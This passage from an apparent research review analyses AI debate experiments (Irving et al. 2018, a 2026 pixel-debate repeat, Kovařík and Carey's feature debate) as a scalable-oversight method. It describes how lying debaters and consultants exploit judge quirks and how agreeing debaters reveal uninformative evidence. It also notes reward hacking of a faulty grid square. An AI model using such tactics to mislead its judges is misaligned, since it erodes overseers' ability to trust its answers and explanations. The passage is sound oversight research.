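Other pixels could sway the judge because of a quirk in the network. The judge had learned from random sets of pixels, not from sets that two search programs had built together. Both players can benefit from such quirks, since even an honest player has reason to reveal a meaningless pixel that happens to raise the score for 5. The 2026 repeat found that judges trained on random selections can be exploited in this way. Irving and colleagues say in their announcement that debate is not meant to solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are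 inputs designed to make a classifier fail.

Players were rewarded only for winning, not for the margin, so a player that could win with any of 20 pixels had no reason to prefer the most informative one. The search might still favour a pixel that beat a wide range of replies, because it would win more rollouts, but ties were broken at random. Some of the pixels in an easy win may therefore be there by chance. Irving and colleagues discuss having the judge in debates generally award a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner. In the pixel game, this would favour the pixel most persuasive to this judge.

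Which pixels the honest player revealed also depended on the lie. In the invented endgame above, it reveals B if the lie is 3 and A if the lie is 8, for the same image. Nine lies about one image can produce nine different sets of honest pixels. At best, a record explains why the image shows a 5 rather than an 8, but not what makes it a 5 in general.

Irving and colleagues' intuition, however, is that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. If they are right because the true digit leaves more traces in an image, the honest player's pixels should usually be good evidence about the digit. The win rates fit this explanation, but they also fit a less interesting one, in which the judge already leans towards the true digit and the two players' efforts largely cancel out.

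### Why the liar succeeded with 8s and 9s

Irving and colleagues also recorded which digits the judge confused. When the judge saw six random pixels, its errors were spread over the digits with no obvious pattern. In debates with precommitment, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

The paper calls the pattern "likely an artifact" of the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which means pixels on the digit itself. The announcement says only that it may be one. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, an honest player would want to point to a black space where an 8 would have a white stroke, but the rule did not allow this.

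The digits on a pocket calculator show why the restriction would favour 8 and 9, the two lies that worked best in the experiment. An 8 lights up all seven segments, so no lit segment that a player reveals can rule it out. A 9 with a bottom bar contains all the segments of five other digits (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7), so no lit segment can rule it out when the true digit is one of those. Of the remaining digits, 0 and 3 each contain two others, and the rest contain one or none.

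Handwriting is less tidy, but a 5 still differs from an 8 mainly in its gaps. If someone drew strokes through those gaps, anyone would read the digit as an 8. In the labelling-rule sense, the black pixels in the gaps therefore matter a great deal to the true answer, probably more than any small group of white ones. Yet they could never appear in a debate, whether the honest player won or lost. Even when the 5 beats the 8, the record contains only white pixels, so someone who read it as an explanation would not learn about the gaps.

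A judge can partly infer a gap that nobody shows. Suppose a judge sees four of a calculator digit's lit segments, selected at random, and all four belong to a 5. A 5 has five lit segments, so there are five possible sets of four. An 8 has seven lit segments and 35 possible sets. That makes this set seven times as likely if the digit is a 5, and a judge that considered both digits equally likely beforehand should be 88% confident in the 5. The absence of the two segments that an 8 has and a 5 lacks is evidence because a random draw from an 8 would probably have included at least one of them.

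This reasoning fails when players choose the evidence, since a segment may be missing only because nobody wanted to show it. On a calculator, the liar gains nothing by choosing which segments to show, because every set of four segments from the 5 is equally strong evidence. Handwritten shapes vary, so the liar can look for parts of a particular 5 that 8s cover more often than other 5s do. The judge then treats these pixels as a random sample, although the liar selected them. This plausibly explains how the lies worked, but Irving and colleagues did not test it.

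A judge that knew what each player had claimed and revealed could also draw conclusions from what a player failed to reveal. A player who truthfully claims that a digit is an 8 can reveal a pixel from one of the strokes that a 5 lacks, so if the player arguing for 8 never does, there is probably no such stroke. The 2018 judge could not draw this conclusion because its network received only the visible pixels, without the players' claims or any record of who had revealed which pixel. The experimenters used the claims only afterwards, when they compared the two scores. Debaters who can talk, as in the informal cat-or-dog game, can also get around the restriction by saying that a space is empty and challenging the opponent to show otherwise.

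Letting the players reveal black pixels would test the explanation. The judge's input would not need to change, because the grid that marks visible pixels already distinguishes a revealed black pixel from a hidden one. The judge would need retraining on sets that include black pixels, and the search would have to cover several times as many moves. If lies about 8 and 9 then became no more successful than other lies, the rule against revealing black pixels was the cause. If they were still more successful, the cause would more likely lie in the judge.

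### Tests that would show whether the pixels matter

Replacing the judge would show how far the winning pixels depended on one network. An experimenter could show the six pixels from each finished game to new judges. A network with the same design but a new random starting point would reveal quirks of a single training run. A network of a different design would reveal quirks of the architecture, and a person shown the pixels and the two claims would reveal quirks common to both networks.

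The results would need separate counts for honest wins and successful lies. Both players fitted their pixels to the original judge, so changing the judge would probably weaken both. If the lies stopped working but the honest player's pixels still persuaded the new judge, overall accuracy could rise. The right baseline is how often random pixels lead the new judge to prefer the true digit to the same rival, which the original experiment did not measure. Agreement between judges would still prove little about a 5 passed off as an 8, since every judge limited to white pixels would lack the same evidence.

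A deletion test would work better here if it replaced the honest player's three pixels in a record with three random white pixels from the same image. Removing them would leave the judge with only three pixels, when it was trained on six. If the replacement changed the verdict, the original pixels were decisive for this judge.

Testing the digit itself is harder, because erasing six pixels out of 150 leaves it readable. A test that deleted only the six winning pixels would suggest that they don't matter, and deleting almost any other six would give the same result. The experimenter would have to erase a piece of stroke around each honest pixel, ask people to name the digit again, and compare the result with erasing equally large pieces elsewhere. To test the gaps, the experimenter would draw in the missing strokes and ask people to name the digit again.

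Precision is easier to measure because it doesn't require a judge or altered images. For a debate between 5 and 8, the experimenter would find all the 5s and 8s in MNIST that are white at the honest player's three positions, then calculate what share are 5s. Repeating this with random positions from the same image would show whether the honest player's pixels were better evidence about the digit than random ones. Because handwriting varies in position, the count would have to include images with white pixels close to the chosen positions.

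Irving and colleagues report none of these tests, and no later publication is known to apply them to the 2018 games. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the 2026 repeat, comes closest because it trains new judges for a similar game. But its players choose fresh evidence for each new judge, so its results don't show whether evidence that convinced one judge would convince another.

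## The 2026 repeat with one-sided advice and trained judges

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether two opponents choose better evidence than a single adviser. Its judge had also learned from random pixels, so it could not show how a judge trained on debates would do. The unreviewed LessWrong post from August 2026 addresses both gaps with a new version of the game, and its author released the code, the trained judges and the saved results.

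### Four cells out of 36

The author divided each image into a grid of 36 cells. The judge sees four of them, with every other pixel set to zero. Each choice of four cells is a mask, and each image has 58,905 possible masks. The background of ordinary MNIST images is also zero, so an empty cell that a player reveals may look the same as a hidden one. The new game therefore doesn't settle whether showing the judge the gaps in a digit would have helped honest players against lies about 8 and 9.

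Besides MNIST, the author used two standard image collections with ten classes each: FashionMNIST, with small grey pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, with small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The author also made a "whitened" copy of each collection by rescaling and mixing the pixel values so that every class has the same average image and the pixels within each class are uncorrelated. This removes simple cues, such as one kind of garment being brighter than another, so a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels can do no better than chance.

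Whitening may also have added a cue to each image's label. The author applied a different transformation to each class, using the true labels of both the training and test images, so an image may carry traces of its class's transformation. That would explain why a network that sees whole images identifies 97.0% of the whitened garments but only 90.5% of the ordinary ones. If so, a cell can carry information about the label that is unrelated to the garment's shape.

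The judge was a small convolutional network trained with random masks. Given one random mask per image, it was right 60.6% of the time on MNIST and 39.3% on CIFAR-10. Better masks could have made it almost as accurate as the network that sees whole images. The author found the mask for each image that made the judge most confident in that network's answer. With these masks, the judge was right on 99.2% of MNIST images and 70.2% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.2% and 70.9% for the other network.

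### What the consultant and the debaters try to achieve

The consultant picks the class and mask that the judge gives the highest probability. In the two-turn debate, the first debater names a class and reveals two cells, and the opponent then reveals two more. In the four-turn debate, they take turns revealing one cell at a time. With the frozen judge, the opponent has no answer of its own and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first debater's class.

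Both players use exact minimax, working backwards from every possible ending and assuming the opponent makes the best reply at each step. The two-turn game has few enough possible endings to check them all (630 × 561 = 353,430 for each image), unlike the 2018 game.

No player is assigned to be honest. The first debater can name any class, and names the one it can defend best. The study therefore measures success in two ways. Selection accuracy is how often the named class is the true one, and judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top class is the true one.

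The author treats selection accuracy as the main measure because people would use the agent's answer in deployment. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) also argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods, and proposes one based on differences in the agents' scores. Judge accuracy is still more informative for someone who wants to read the cells as an explanation, since it depends on what the judge can learn from them, but neither measure identifies the cells that mattered.

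An invented example shows how an opponent can change the agent's answer. The image is a 5. The first debater is considering two plans, and the opponent has two possible replies. The table gives the judge's confidence in the class the first debater named.

| Opponent's reply | Name 8, reveal pair P | Name 5, reveal pair Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pair R | 99.9% | 90% |
| Pair S | 5% | 40% |

A consultant chooses all four cells, so it names 8 and shows P with R. A debater has to expect the worst reply, which would leave the judge 5% confident in the answer if the debater names 8 and 40% confident if it names 5. The debater therefore names 5, which is correct. But the judge now sees Q and S, and if it gives 45% to 3 and only 40% to 5, its verdict is wrong even though the debater's answer is right.

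### Results with a frozen judge

The table gives selection accuracy in percent, except in the two columns marked "judge", which give judge accuracy. For "all masks averaged", the judge looks at each of the 58,905 masks in turn instead of at selected evidence, and the answer is the class with the highest average probability.

| Images | One random mask (judge) | All masks averaged | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Two-turn debate (judge) |
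|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59 | 93.53 | 90.44 | 95.25 | 88.81 |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99 | 94.73 | 71.95 | 93.00 | 72.82 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.66 | 79.41 | 72.59 | 79.50 | 76.22 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.61 | 72.50 | 50.62 | 73.30 | 62.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30 | 49.09 | 40.86 | 47.84 | 42.44 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04 | 44.35 | 31.53 | 40.34 | 32.16 |

Debate produced better answers than consultancy on all six sets of images, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points counting the four-turn games. The consultant sees the whole image, yet it named the wrong digit for 28% of the whitened MNIST images because the most persuasive mask supported that digit. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that when language models could choose which answer to argue for, wrong answers convinced the judges less often in debate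 than in consultancy.

The comparison with averaging is much less favourable to debate. Two-turn debate did better than averaging on three sets of images and worse on the other three. Its 1.7-point lead on MNIST is too large to be explained by the choice of 10,000 test images, but the author trained only one such judge for each set, and another judge might give a different result. Every method also scored well below what the best masks could achieve, except on MNIST, where the gap was only about four points.

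The author concludes that the opponent works mainly as a regularizer, something that stops an optimiser from going to extremes. A few unusual masks make the judge very confident in a wrong class. A consultant can search for these masks and show them to the judge. A debater controls only half the cells, so the opponent can use the other half to spoil the combination. Averaging has much the same effect, because a few unusual masks hardly change an average over 58,905 masks.

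This differs from the usual theoretical case for debate, in which an opponent lets a limited judge check claims that the judge could not check from one-sided evidence. If that were happening here, debate should have clearly beaten averaging. The table doesn't rule out a small effect of this kind, but most of debate's lead over consultancy seems to come from the consultant doing badly.

The last column matters most for explanation. On whitened MNIST the debater named the right digit in 93.0% of games, but the judge picked the right digit from the cells in only 72.8%. In at least a fifth of the games, then, someone given the record as an explanation would get the right answer alongside cells that led the judge to a different digit. This is partly because the opponent chose half the cells to make the answer look doubtful. The author suggests trying a game where the first debater reveals three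 cells and the opponent only one.

### Limiting how hard the agents optimise

To find out how these results depend on the agents' strength, the author used quantilizers. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the concern with the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

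A quantilizer starts from a trusted way of choosing, such as choosing at random or imitating a person. It ranks the options by score and then draws one from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. With 1,000 equally likely options and q = 1%, it draws one of the ten best, each with a probability of 10%. Each had a probability of 0.1% under random choice, so no option becomes more than 1/q = 100 times as likely. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of choosing at random, however harmful the individual options are.

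In the image study, a consultant of this kind ranks the masks for each class by the judge's confidence and averages the top k confidence scores. It names the class with the highest average, then shows the judge a random mask from that class's top k. When k is 1, this is the ordinary consultant. When k is 58,905, it averages over all masks to choose the class and shows a completely random mask. Debaters likewise choose at random among their k best moves. The author did not randomise the choice of class because a random class would be right only 10% of the time.

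As the consultant optimised harder, its answers got worse almost without interruption on all six image sets. The total fall ranged from 3.1 points on MNIST to 22.8 on whitened MNIST. At full optimisation, debate's accuracy was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above that of averaging. Even at its best level of optimisation, debate exceeded averaging by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets.

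The judge's own accuracy, by contrast, rose on five of the six sets as the consultant began to select evidence, then fell as the consultant started to exploit the judge. On whitened MNIST, it rose from 58.0% with a random mask to a peak of 79.5%, then dropped to 72.0% at full strength. Moderate selection therefore gave the judge the most useful cells, while the consultant's answers were best with hardly any selection.

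Making the opponent stronger than the first debater also moved the two measures in opposite directions. The first debater's answer was correct slightly more often, on all six sets in the two-turn game and five of six in the four-turn game. But judges were less accurate, because the stronger opponent was better at choosing cells that hid the answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also found that quantilizers can limit the damage from a flawed score. Agents moved around a grid in which some squares were worth 0.9, while one faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the faulty square. A quantilizing agent collected about the same displayed reward but much more true reward.

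The protection depends on where the errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, where the score overrates one that is already common. Even limited optimisation of that score cut the true reward from about 0.31 to 0.04. A debate judge would have a similar problem if its bias affected ordinary evidence as well as rare masks, because averaging over random evidence would not remove the bias.

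As the author acknowledges, random masks work well on these images because the class that looks most likely across many masks is usually the true one. Random lines from a book would seldom help answer a particular question about it. Averaging may therefore be a strong alternative to debate for small images but a poor one for long texts.

### Training the judge on the evidence it will see

The theory behind debate assumes a judge that is limited only in computing power and knows that opponents selected the evidence, but the frozen judge treats every mask as random. The author therefore trained new judges on the games. At each step, the agents play their best game against the current judge. A small weight update then moves the judge's output towards the true label, and the agents adapt to the updated judge in the next game.

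This training needs the true labels, which is why Irving and colleagues froze their judges. The author uses it to test whether debate works for the expected reason. If opponents help only when the judge is easy to exploit, the advantage of having one should disappear once the judge has learned how the agents choose.

Checking every possible game at every step would have taken too long, so the consultant picked the best of 1,296 random masks and the debaters searched the same number of possible endings. This makes the effect of training the judge harder to isolate. With the consultant, accuracy on whitened FashionMNIST rose from 50.6% for the frozen judge to 75.5% for a trained judge that could see the consultant's claim, but the trained judge also faced a weaker search. That search was still fairly strong, because the best of 1,296 random masks ranks about 45th among all 58,905 on average,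 so training probably accounts for much of the improvement.

The author also tried two other scoring rules. Under the first rule, which the frozen judge's games used, the opponent is only a critic. The author worried that this makes criticism too easy, since a critic never has to offer anything better. Under both new rules, the opponent also names a class, which may be the same as the first debater's, and the payoff is the judge's score for the first debater's class minus its score for the opponent's. The opponent names its class as soon as it has heard the first debater's under the second rule, but only after all four cells are visible under the third.

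### When the judge does not know the claim

In one set of experiments, the judge had to identify the digit from the selected cells alone, as in 2018. The table shows the results on MNIST in percent. The shuffled controls are separate judges that received the four selected cells in random order, with no information about who had revealed each one.

| Scoring rule | Turns | Selection accuracy | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled control |
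|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent only criticises | 2 | 92.60 | 92.30 | 86.98 |
| Opponent only criticises | 4 | 86.81 | 85.19 | 73.67 |
| Opponent names a class early | 2 | 93.80 | 58.41 | 57.85 |
| Opponent names a class early | 4 | 88.62 | 58.55 | 57.77 |
| Opponent names a class last | 2 | 88.08 | 87.83 | 86.80 |
| Opponent names a class last | 4 | 84.61 | 81.35 | 72.48 |

The judge was right 95.8% of the time with consultancy, more often than with any form of debate. Two-turn debates did better than four-turn debates under two of the rules, which the author could not explain. The reason may be a narrower search, because each player in the four-turn game considered only six cells at a time. When the players could search exhaustively against the frozen judge, two and four turns gave almost the same results on MNIST (95.25% and 95.30%).

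Knowing who revealed each cell gained the judge 5.3 points in the two-turn game with a pure critic and 11.5 in the four-turn game, so the debaters' choices were informative in themselves, as in the three-feature debate. The gap is an imperfect measure of this effect because each control was a new judge with its own training, and the agents had reason to choose different cells against it.

The author also points out that the names may help for an uninteresting reason. The first debater chooses cells that favour its claim, so a judge that knows which cells it chose can guess the hidden claim. The judge may then be using the cells to recover an answer the agent has already worked out, instead of weighing the arguments on each side.

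### Right answers with nearly random cells

When the opponent had to name its class early, the first debater named the right digit in 88.6% to 93.8% of games, but the judge's accuracy was only about 58%. The frozen judge had done slightly better with a single random mask (60.6%).

The payoff explains this. Suppose the first debater says the image is a 5, and the opponent would lose by naming any other digit. The opponent does best by also saying 5, because the two scores then cancel and the payoff is zero instead of a loss. The payoff is then zero whatever cells they show, so neither debater has a reason to show a useful one, and the judge sees cells that are, in the author's words, "effectively random".

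The answer can stay accurate because, if the first debater had named a wrong digit, the opponent could have named the right one and revealed cells that supported it. The first debater's choice of digit therefore depends on evidence that would have come out in a different game, and none of that evidence has to appear in the game the debaters actually play.

In the two-turn version, the debater answered correctly but the judge reached the wrong verdict in at least 35% of games. In most games, the cells shown with the debater's answer would be no better than cells drawn at random, but people who checked only the answers would see nearly 94% accuracy and might reasonably assume that the cells were good evidence.

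Making the opponent name its class last removes the problem, because the first debater has to reveal its cells before it knows whether the opponent will agree. Judge accuracy rose to 87.8% in the two-turn game, though selection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 88.1%. The author recommends this rule over forbidding agreement, because a ban would require deciding whether two answers are really different, which is often hard for open-ended questions.

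### When the judge knows the claim

In the other main set of experiments, the judge also saw the class that each debater had named. The author considers this more realistic, since people who consult an AI system hear its answer. The judge learned to adopt the claim in nearly all cases, and its accuracy matched the agent's selection accuracy almost exactly in every version. On MNIST, both were 94.4% for consultancy and about 94% for the best two-turn debates.

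Debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy. Its best result was a lead of 0.8 points (76.2% against 75.5%) on whitened FashionMNIST, under the rule with early naming. In a separate run on CIFAR-10 it led by one point, which the author estimates is not statistically significant. The shuffled controls also came within about two points of the judges that knew who had revealed each cell, and sometimes did better. These judges had a somewhat different network design from the ones that did not see the claim, which could explain part of the change.

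A judge that adopts nearly every claim can still keep the agent fairly honest. Because the judge learns from true labels, it learns to give less weight to claims that the visible cells contradict. The agent therefore avoids lies that those cells would expose, but it still tells others. On MNIST, the agent named the wrong digit about 6% of the time, while the network that sees whole images is wrong less than 1% of the time.

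The cells therefore matter because they limit which claims the agent can get away with, though the record of a single game doesn't show this. In a particular game, the claim may be enough to settle the verdict, and other cells might have led to the same verdict. The cells might then not be decisive for the judge, let alone causally important to the true answer. This is especially likely under the rule with early naming. That rule gave 94.0% judge accuracy on MNIST with the claims visible, and the debaters had the same incentive to agree and then reveal whatever they liked. The author doesn't report how often they did so.

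Accuracy can also be high when the cells do contribute. In a side experiment that used the same judge design for both methods, consultancy reached 76.6% on whitened FashionMNIST, compared with 64.6% for averaging random masks, so selection clearly added something. On CIFAR-10, the results were 47.0% and 46.1%. The accuracy figures can't show whether the FashionMNIST gain came from the cells' contents, their positions, or the accompanying claim.

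In the side experiment, the agents could also attach a symbol, 0 or 1, to each cell they revealed. The symbols had no fixed meaning, so the agents and the judge could have developed a simple language for arguments. In the debates, the first debater's symbols mostly repeated its claim, which the judge could already see. At most 1.9% of the symbols' information was about the true class beyond that claim, and accuracy hardly changed.

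The author also trained judges to say only whether the first debater's claim was correct. Selection accuracy fell to about 10% for ten of the thirteen judges, the same as guessing, even though the judges' training errors fell steadily. Once the agents have stopped making true claims, a judge can presumably do well at this task by rejecting every claim, but its verdicts would not help anyone find the right class.

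### Testing the cells directly

All these results come from small networks and small pictures, and the author doesn't rule out that larger judges could make better use of an opponent. The study also doesn't test whether changing a cell changes the verdict or the true label. The claim that the cells are near-random after an agreement is a fairly safe inference from the judge's low accuracy and the structure of the payoff.

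The trained judges are publicly available, so a direct test would take little effort. An experimenter could take finished games in which the judge saw the claim, keep the claim, and replace the four chosen cells with four random ones from the same image. If the verdict rarely changed, it depended mostly on the claim. Replacing only the first debater's cells would show whether its evidence contributed more than the opponent's.

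That would still test the judge. Testing the true answer would require people to relabel altered images, as with the 2018 digits. The whitened images would be unsuitable because people may not be able to recognise what they show.

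## Debates over features with an ideally rational judge

The judges in both pixel experiments were small networks, so quirks in those networks may have caused some of the gap between decisive and important evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a judge without such quirks. It knows how probable every possible world is and updates correctly on each piece of evidence it sees, with one deliberate exception. Decisive and important evidence still differ, because the judge has time for only part of the evidence.

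### The rules of a feature debate

A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. In the digit game, the features would be pixels. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function f of the features, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f takes only the values 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each names an answer. A randomly chosen debater then goes first, and they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.

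The debaters never misstate a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by assuming the judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater lied about a feature, the opponent would point it out, and the judge would check that feature and penalise the lie.

The judge's final belief is the expected value of f given the 2N revealed features:

f̂ = E[f | revealed features]

Debater 1 names the answer a1 and debater 2 names a2. Each wants its own answer to be close to the judge's belief and the opponent's to be far from it:

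payoff to debater 1 = |f̂ − a2| − |f̂ − a1|

According to a footnote, the judge treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, although two opposing debaters chose every one. This naivety about the debaters is the exception to the judge's otherwise ideal rationality, and all of the paper's results depend on it.

### Optimal play and the length of the debate

When the debaters name different answers, one wants the judge's final belief to be high and the other wants it to be low. If the debater who wants a high value moves first, optimal play leads to

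f̂↑↓ = max over i1, min over i2, …, max over i(2N−1), min over i(2N) of f̂

Here i1 is the first feature revealed, i2 the second, and so on. Both debaters play by minimax, like the players in the 2026 pixel games. Swapping the two debaters gives a second value, f̂↓↑, which is never lower than the first because moving second is never a disadvantage. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers to name are exactly those between the two values. The debaters therefore do best by predicting what the judge will conclude, whether or not that conclusion is right.

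Suppose the question is what share of four machine parts is sound. Each part is equally likely to be sound (1) or faulty (0), and in this world three are sound, so the true answer is 0.75. The world also has many irrelevant features. With N = 1, one debater reveals a sound part and the other reveals the faulty one. The judge counts each of the two hidden parts as half sound and arrives at 0.5. With N = 2, the first debater reveals two sound parts, while the second reveals the faulty part and must then reveal an irrelevant feature. The judge's belief is now 0.625. It reaches 0.75 with N = 3.

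In general, N rounds are enough if f depends on at most N features, because either debater alone could reveal them all. But when f depends on N + 1 features, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the error averages 1/2 over all worlds.

The guarantee does not extend to the evidence the debaters reveal. If both debaters know that full disclosure would establish the true answer, both will name that answer, and neither will then have any reason to reveal a relevant feature, as in the 2026 pixel games when the opponent had to name its class early.

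The examples below assign the true answer to one debater and a false one to the other, to show which evidence wins when the debaters do disagree.

### Conjunctions, where the liar withholds what matters

Suppose the question is whether ten particular features are all 1. Each was set by a fair coin flip, and all ten came up 1. In a three-round debate, the honest debater reveals three of the ten and the liar reveals three irrelevant features. Seven relevant features remain hidden, so the judge gives the true answer a probability of (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%.

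All ten features are causally important, because changing any one of them would change the answer. But none of the revealed features is decisive, since the judge would reach the same verdict without them. The judge reaches that verdict because seven hidden coin flips are unlikely to have all come up 1. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

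If each feature were a coin flip, a single hidden feature would leave the judge's estimate at 1/2. To produce an error of 1, Kovařík and Carey instead draw each feature uniformly from 0 to 1. The chance that a hidden feature is exactly 1 is then zero, so the judge is certain of the wrong answer until it has seen every relevant feature.

With a conjunction, the evidence that wins the debate can also be causally unimportant when the verdict is right. If two of the ten features are 0, the debater arguing for "no" can prove the answer by revealing either one. But neither feature is causally important by the one-at-a-time definition, because changing it to 1 still leaves the other at 0, just as correcting one of two bad credit factors left the penalty in place.

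### Exclusive-or, where every feature matters and none persuades

An exclusive-or question asks whether an odd number of the relevant features are 1, so changing any one of them changes the answer. If the features are coin flips, the judge's estimate stays at exactly 1/2 until the judge has seen them all, because the last hidden feature is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it alone. With N + 1 relevant features, neither debater can reveal them all alone, and either can keep the estimate at 1/2 by revealing irrelevant ones. The best answer to name is then 1/2, even though the true answer is always 0 or 1.

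Measures applied to one component at a time also miss these features. Each feature alone has a precision of 0.5 and shares no information with the answer, but together they determine it. If a debate is long enough to reveal them all, the judge's belief changes only when the last one is revealed. Any of the features would have had the same effect if revealed last, although someone reading the record might credit the one that happened to come last with settling the question.

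A different prior makes the judge overconfident instead of undecided. Suppose there are five relevant features, each with only a 1% chance of being 1, but all five are 1, so the true answer is "odd". The judge initially gives "odd" a probability of 5%. As the features are revealed one by one, this changes to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%, because the judge always expects the remaining features to be 0. In a two-round debate, which ends after four features, whoever moves last can choose the verdict by revealing either another relevant feature or an irrelevant one.

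Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing the order of the debaters. If the reversal changes the judge's final belief by d, optimal play can produce an error of at least d/2. This makes Irving and colleagues' warning about verdicts that swing at the end more precise. The test can miss serious errors, though. In the conjunction example and in exclusive-or with fair coins, the judge does badly even though order makes no difference.

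### Distracting evidence

Some evidence looks damaging until someone explains it. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a company's payment was proper. The liar reveals that the money went to a director's cousin, and the honest debater must then reveal that the board knew this and approved the payment. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with this structure by adding an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. At first, neither affects the judge's belief. When the liar reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer falls to zero, and it recovers only when the honest debater reveals the fix.

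In this world the board approved the payment, so it was proper whether or not the recipient was a cousin. Without that approval, the true answer would change. But the judge had no reason to care about the approval until the liar spoke. If the honest debater then has no turn left to reply, the family connection decides the debate even though it doesn't affect the true answer.

A debater can have turns left but too few to explain every problem. If each problem takes two facts to explain, two problems require four replies, but the honest debater has only three turns in a three-round debate. It also has no chance to present its own evidence.

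### Independent evidence

Debate does better when each feature is a separate clue to some hidden fact X, as when several unrelated test results bear on whether a patient has a disease. Kovařík and Carey assume that the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether X is true, one clue provides no information about the others. The strength of a clue is

strength = log [P(clue | X is true) / P(clue | X is false)]

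The judge starts from the prior log-odds of X and adds the strength of each clue. The "true answer" here is the probability that someone who had seen all the clues would assign to X.

Each debater shows the strongest clues on its side, then turns to irrelevant ones when these run out. The order of play makes no difference. Each clue moves the judge by exactly its strength, so debaters have no overrated clues to exploit, as they did in the three-feature debate, where the judge gave x1 too little weight. For this judge, the most persuasive evidence is also the most informative. But the evidence matters only as information about the answer. Changing it would not change the answer, just as changing a test result doesn't cure the disease.

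The verdict can still be wrong. Suppose the prior is even, twenty clues of strength 0.3 favour X, and two of strength 2.0 count against it. Together they give log-odds of 6 − 4 = +2, or an 88% probability that X is true. The liar, arguing that X is false, can show its two strong clues and then has plenty of irrelevant ones to show.

| Rounds | Clues for X | Clues against X | Judge's log-odds | Judge's probability of X |
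|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4.0 | −3.4 | 3% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 13 | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 14 | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 20 | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 88% |

After two rounds the judge has seen the two strongest clues and weighed them correctly, but is 97% confident in the wrong conclusion. The honest debater still has 18 clues to show, worth 5.4 in total, and the liar has none left that support its side. Giving both sides the same number of turns favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few items. The irrelevant clues also help the liar. Without them, it would have to start revealing clues in favour of X in the third round, and the honest debater would lead from round 8 instead of round 14.

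A clue's strength alone doesn't determine whether it is decisive. In the 14-round debate, removing any one of the honest debater's clues would reverse the verdict, although each is much weaker than either of the liar's. In the 20-round debate, removing any one of the honest debater's clues would not change the verdict.

Kovařík and Carey point out that a debate of this kind can stop as soon as the losing side can no longer catch up. In a ten-round version of the example, the judge could stop after two rounds, because eight more clues would add only 2.4 to a total of −3.4. Stopping early would save time, but the judge would still reach the same wrong verdict.

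The error is also guaranteed to stay within a limit when there is a known limit on how much each feature can change the answer. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on, and the debaters reveal each feature one binary digit at a time. Either debater can then narrow down the answer by revealing the leading digits of the first few features. Kovařík and Carey's proof implies that the error after ten rounds is at most about 0.19, even though most of the features are still hidden.

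### What a judge can infer from what nobody showed

A judge who considers how debaters choose which features to reveal can do much better on some of these questions. In the conjunction example, the liar could have won by revealing a single 0, so if it reveals an irrelevant feature instead, the judge can conclude that all ten features are 1. The judge can do this after one round, even if neither debater reveals a relevant feature. But the judge must know which debater revealed each feature and that the liar saw all of them.

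In the machine parts example, the debater arguing for a low value revealed one faulty part and then an irrelevant feature. A judge who noticed this would conclude there was no second faulty part and arrive at 0.75 instead of 0.625 after two rounds. Similarly, in the third round of the debate about X, the liar shows an irrelevant clue because it has no more evidence against X. If the judge knows there are 22 relevant clues and all those in favour have a strength of 0.3, it can immediately work out the correct total of +2.

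This last inference takes more background knowledge than most judges would have. Economists study the same difficulty in disclosure games, in which interested parties choose which verifiable facts to show a decision maker. The classic argument is that when sellers can prove how good their products are, a sceptical buyer assumes that any seller who doesn't has a bad product, so sellers of all but the worst products reveal their quality.

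Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated decision maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need the parties to compete. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated decision maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that full disclosure follows when, whatever the facts are, at least one party wants them known.

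The N-round guarantee in feature debate fits this pattern. The judge is naive about selection, but the debaters have opposite interests and each has enough turns to reveal everything. Failures begin when the debater who wants the facts known can't show them all. Even then, the debaters' conflict can help. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) find that surprisingly little ability to prove claims is needed if the decision maker knows that the speakers' preferences conflict. But their speakers send messages as well as proof, while feature debaters can only reveal features.

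However, more speakers don't always help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, each speaker may reveal less because others are also speaking, so adding a speaker can leave the decision maker worse off.
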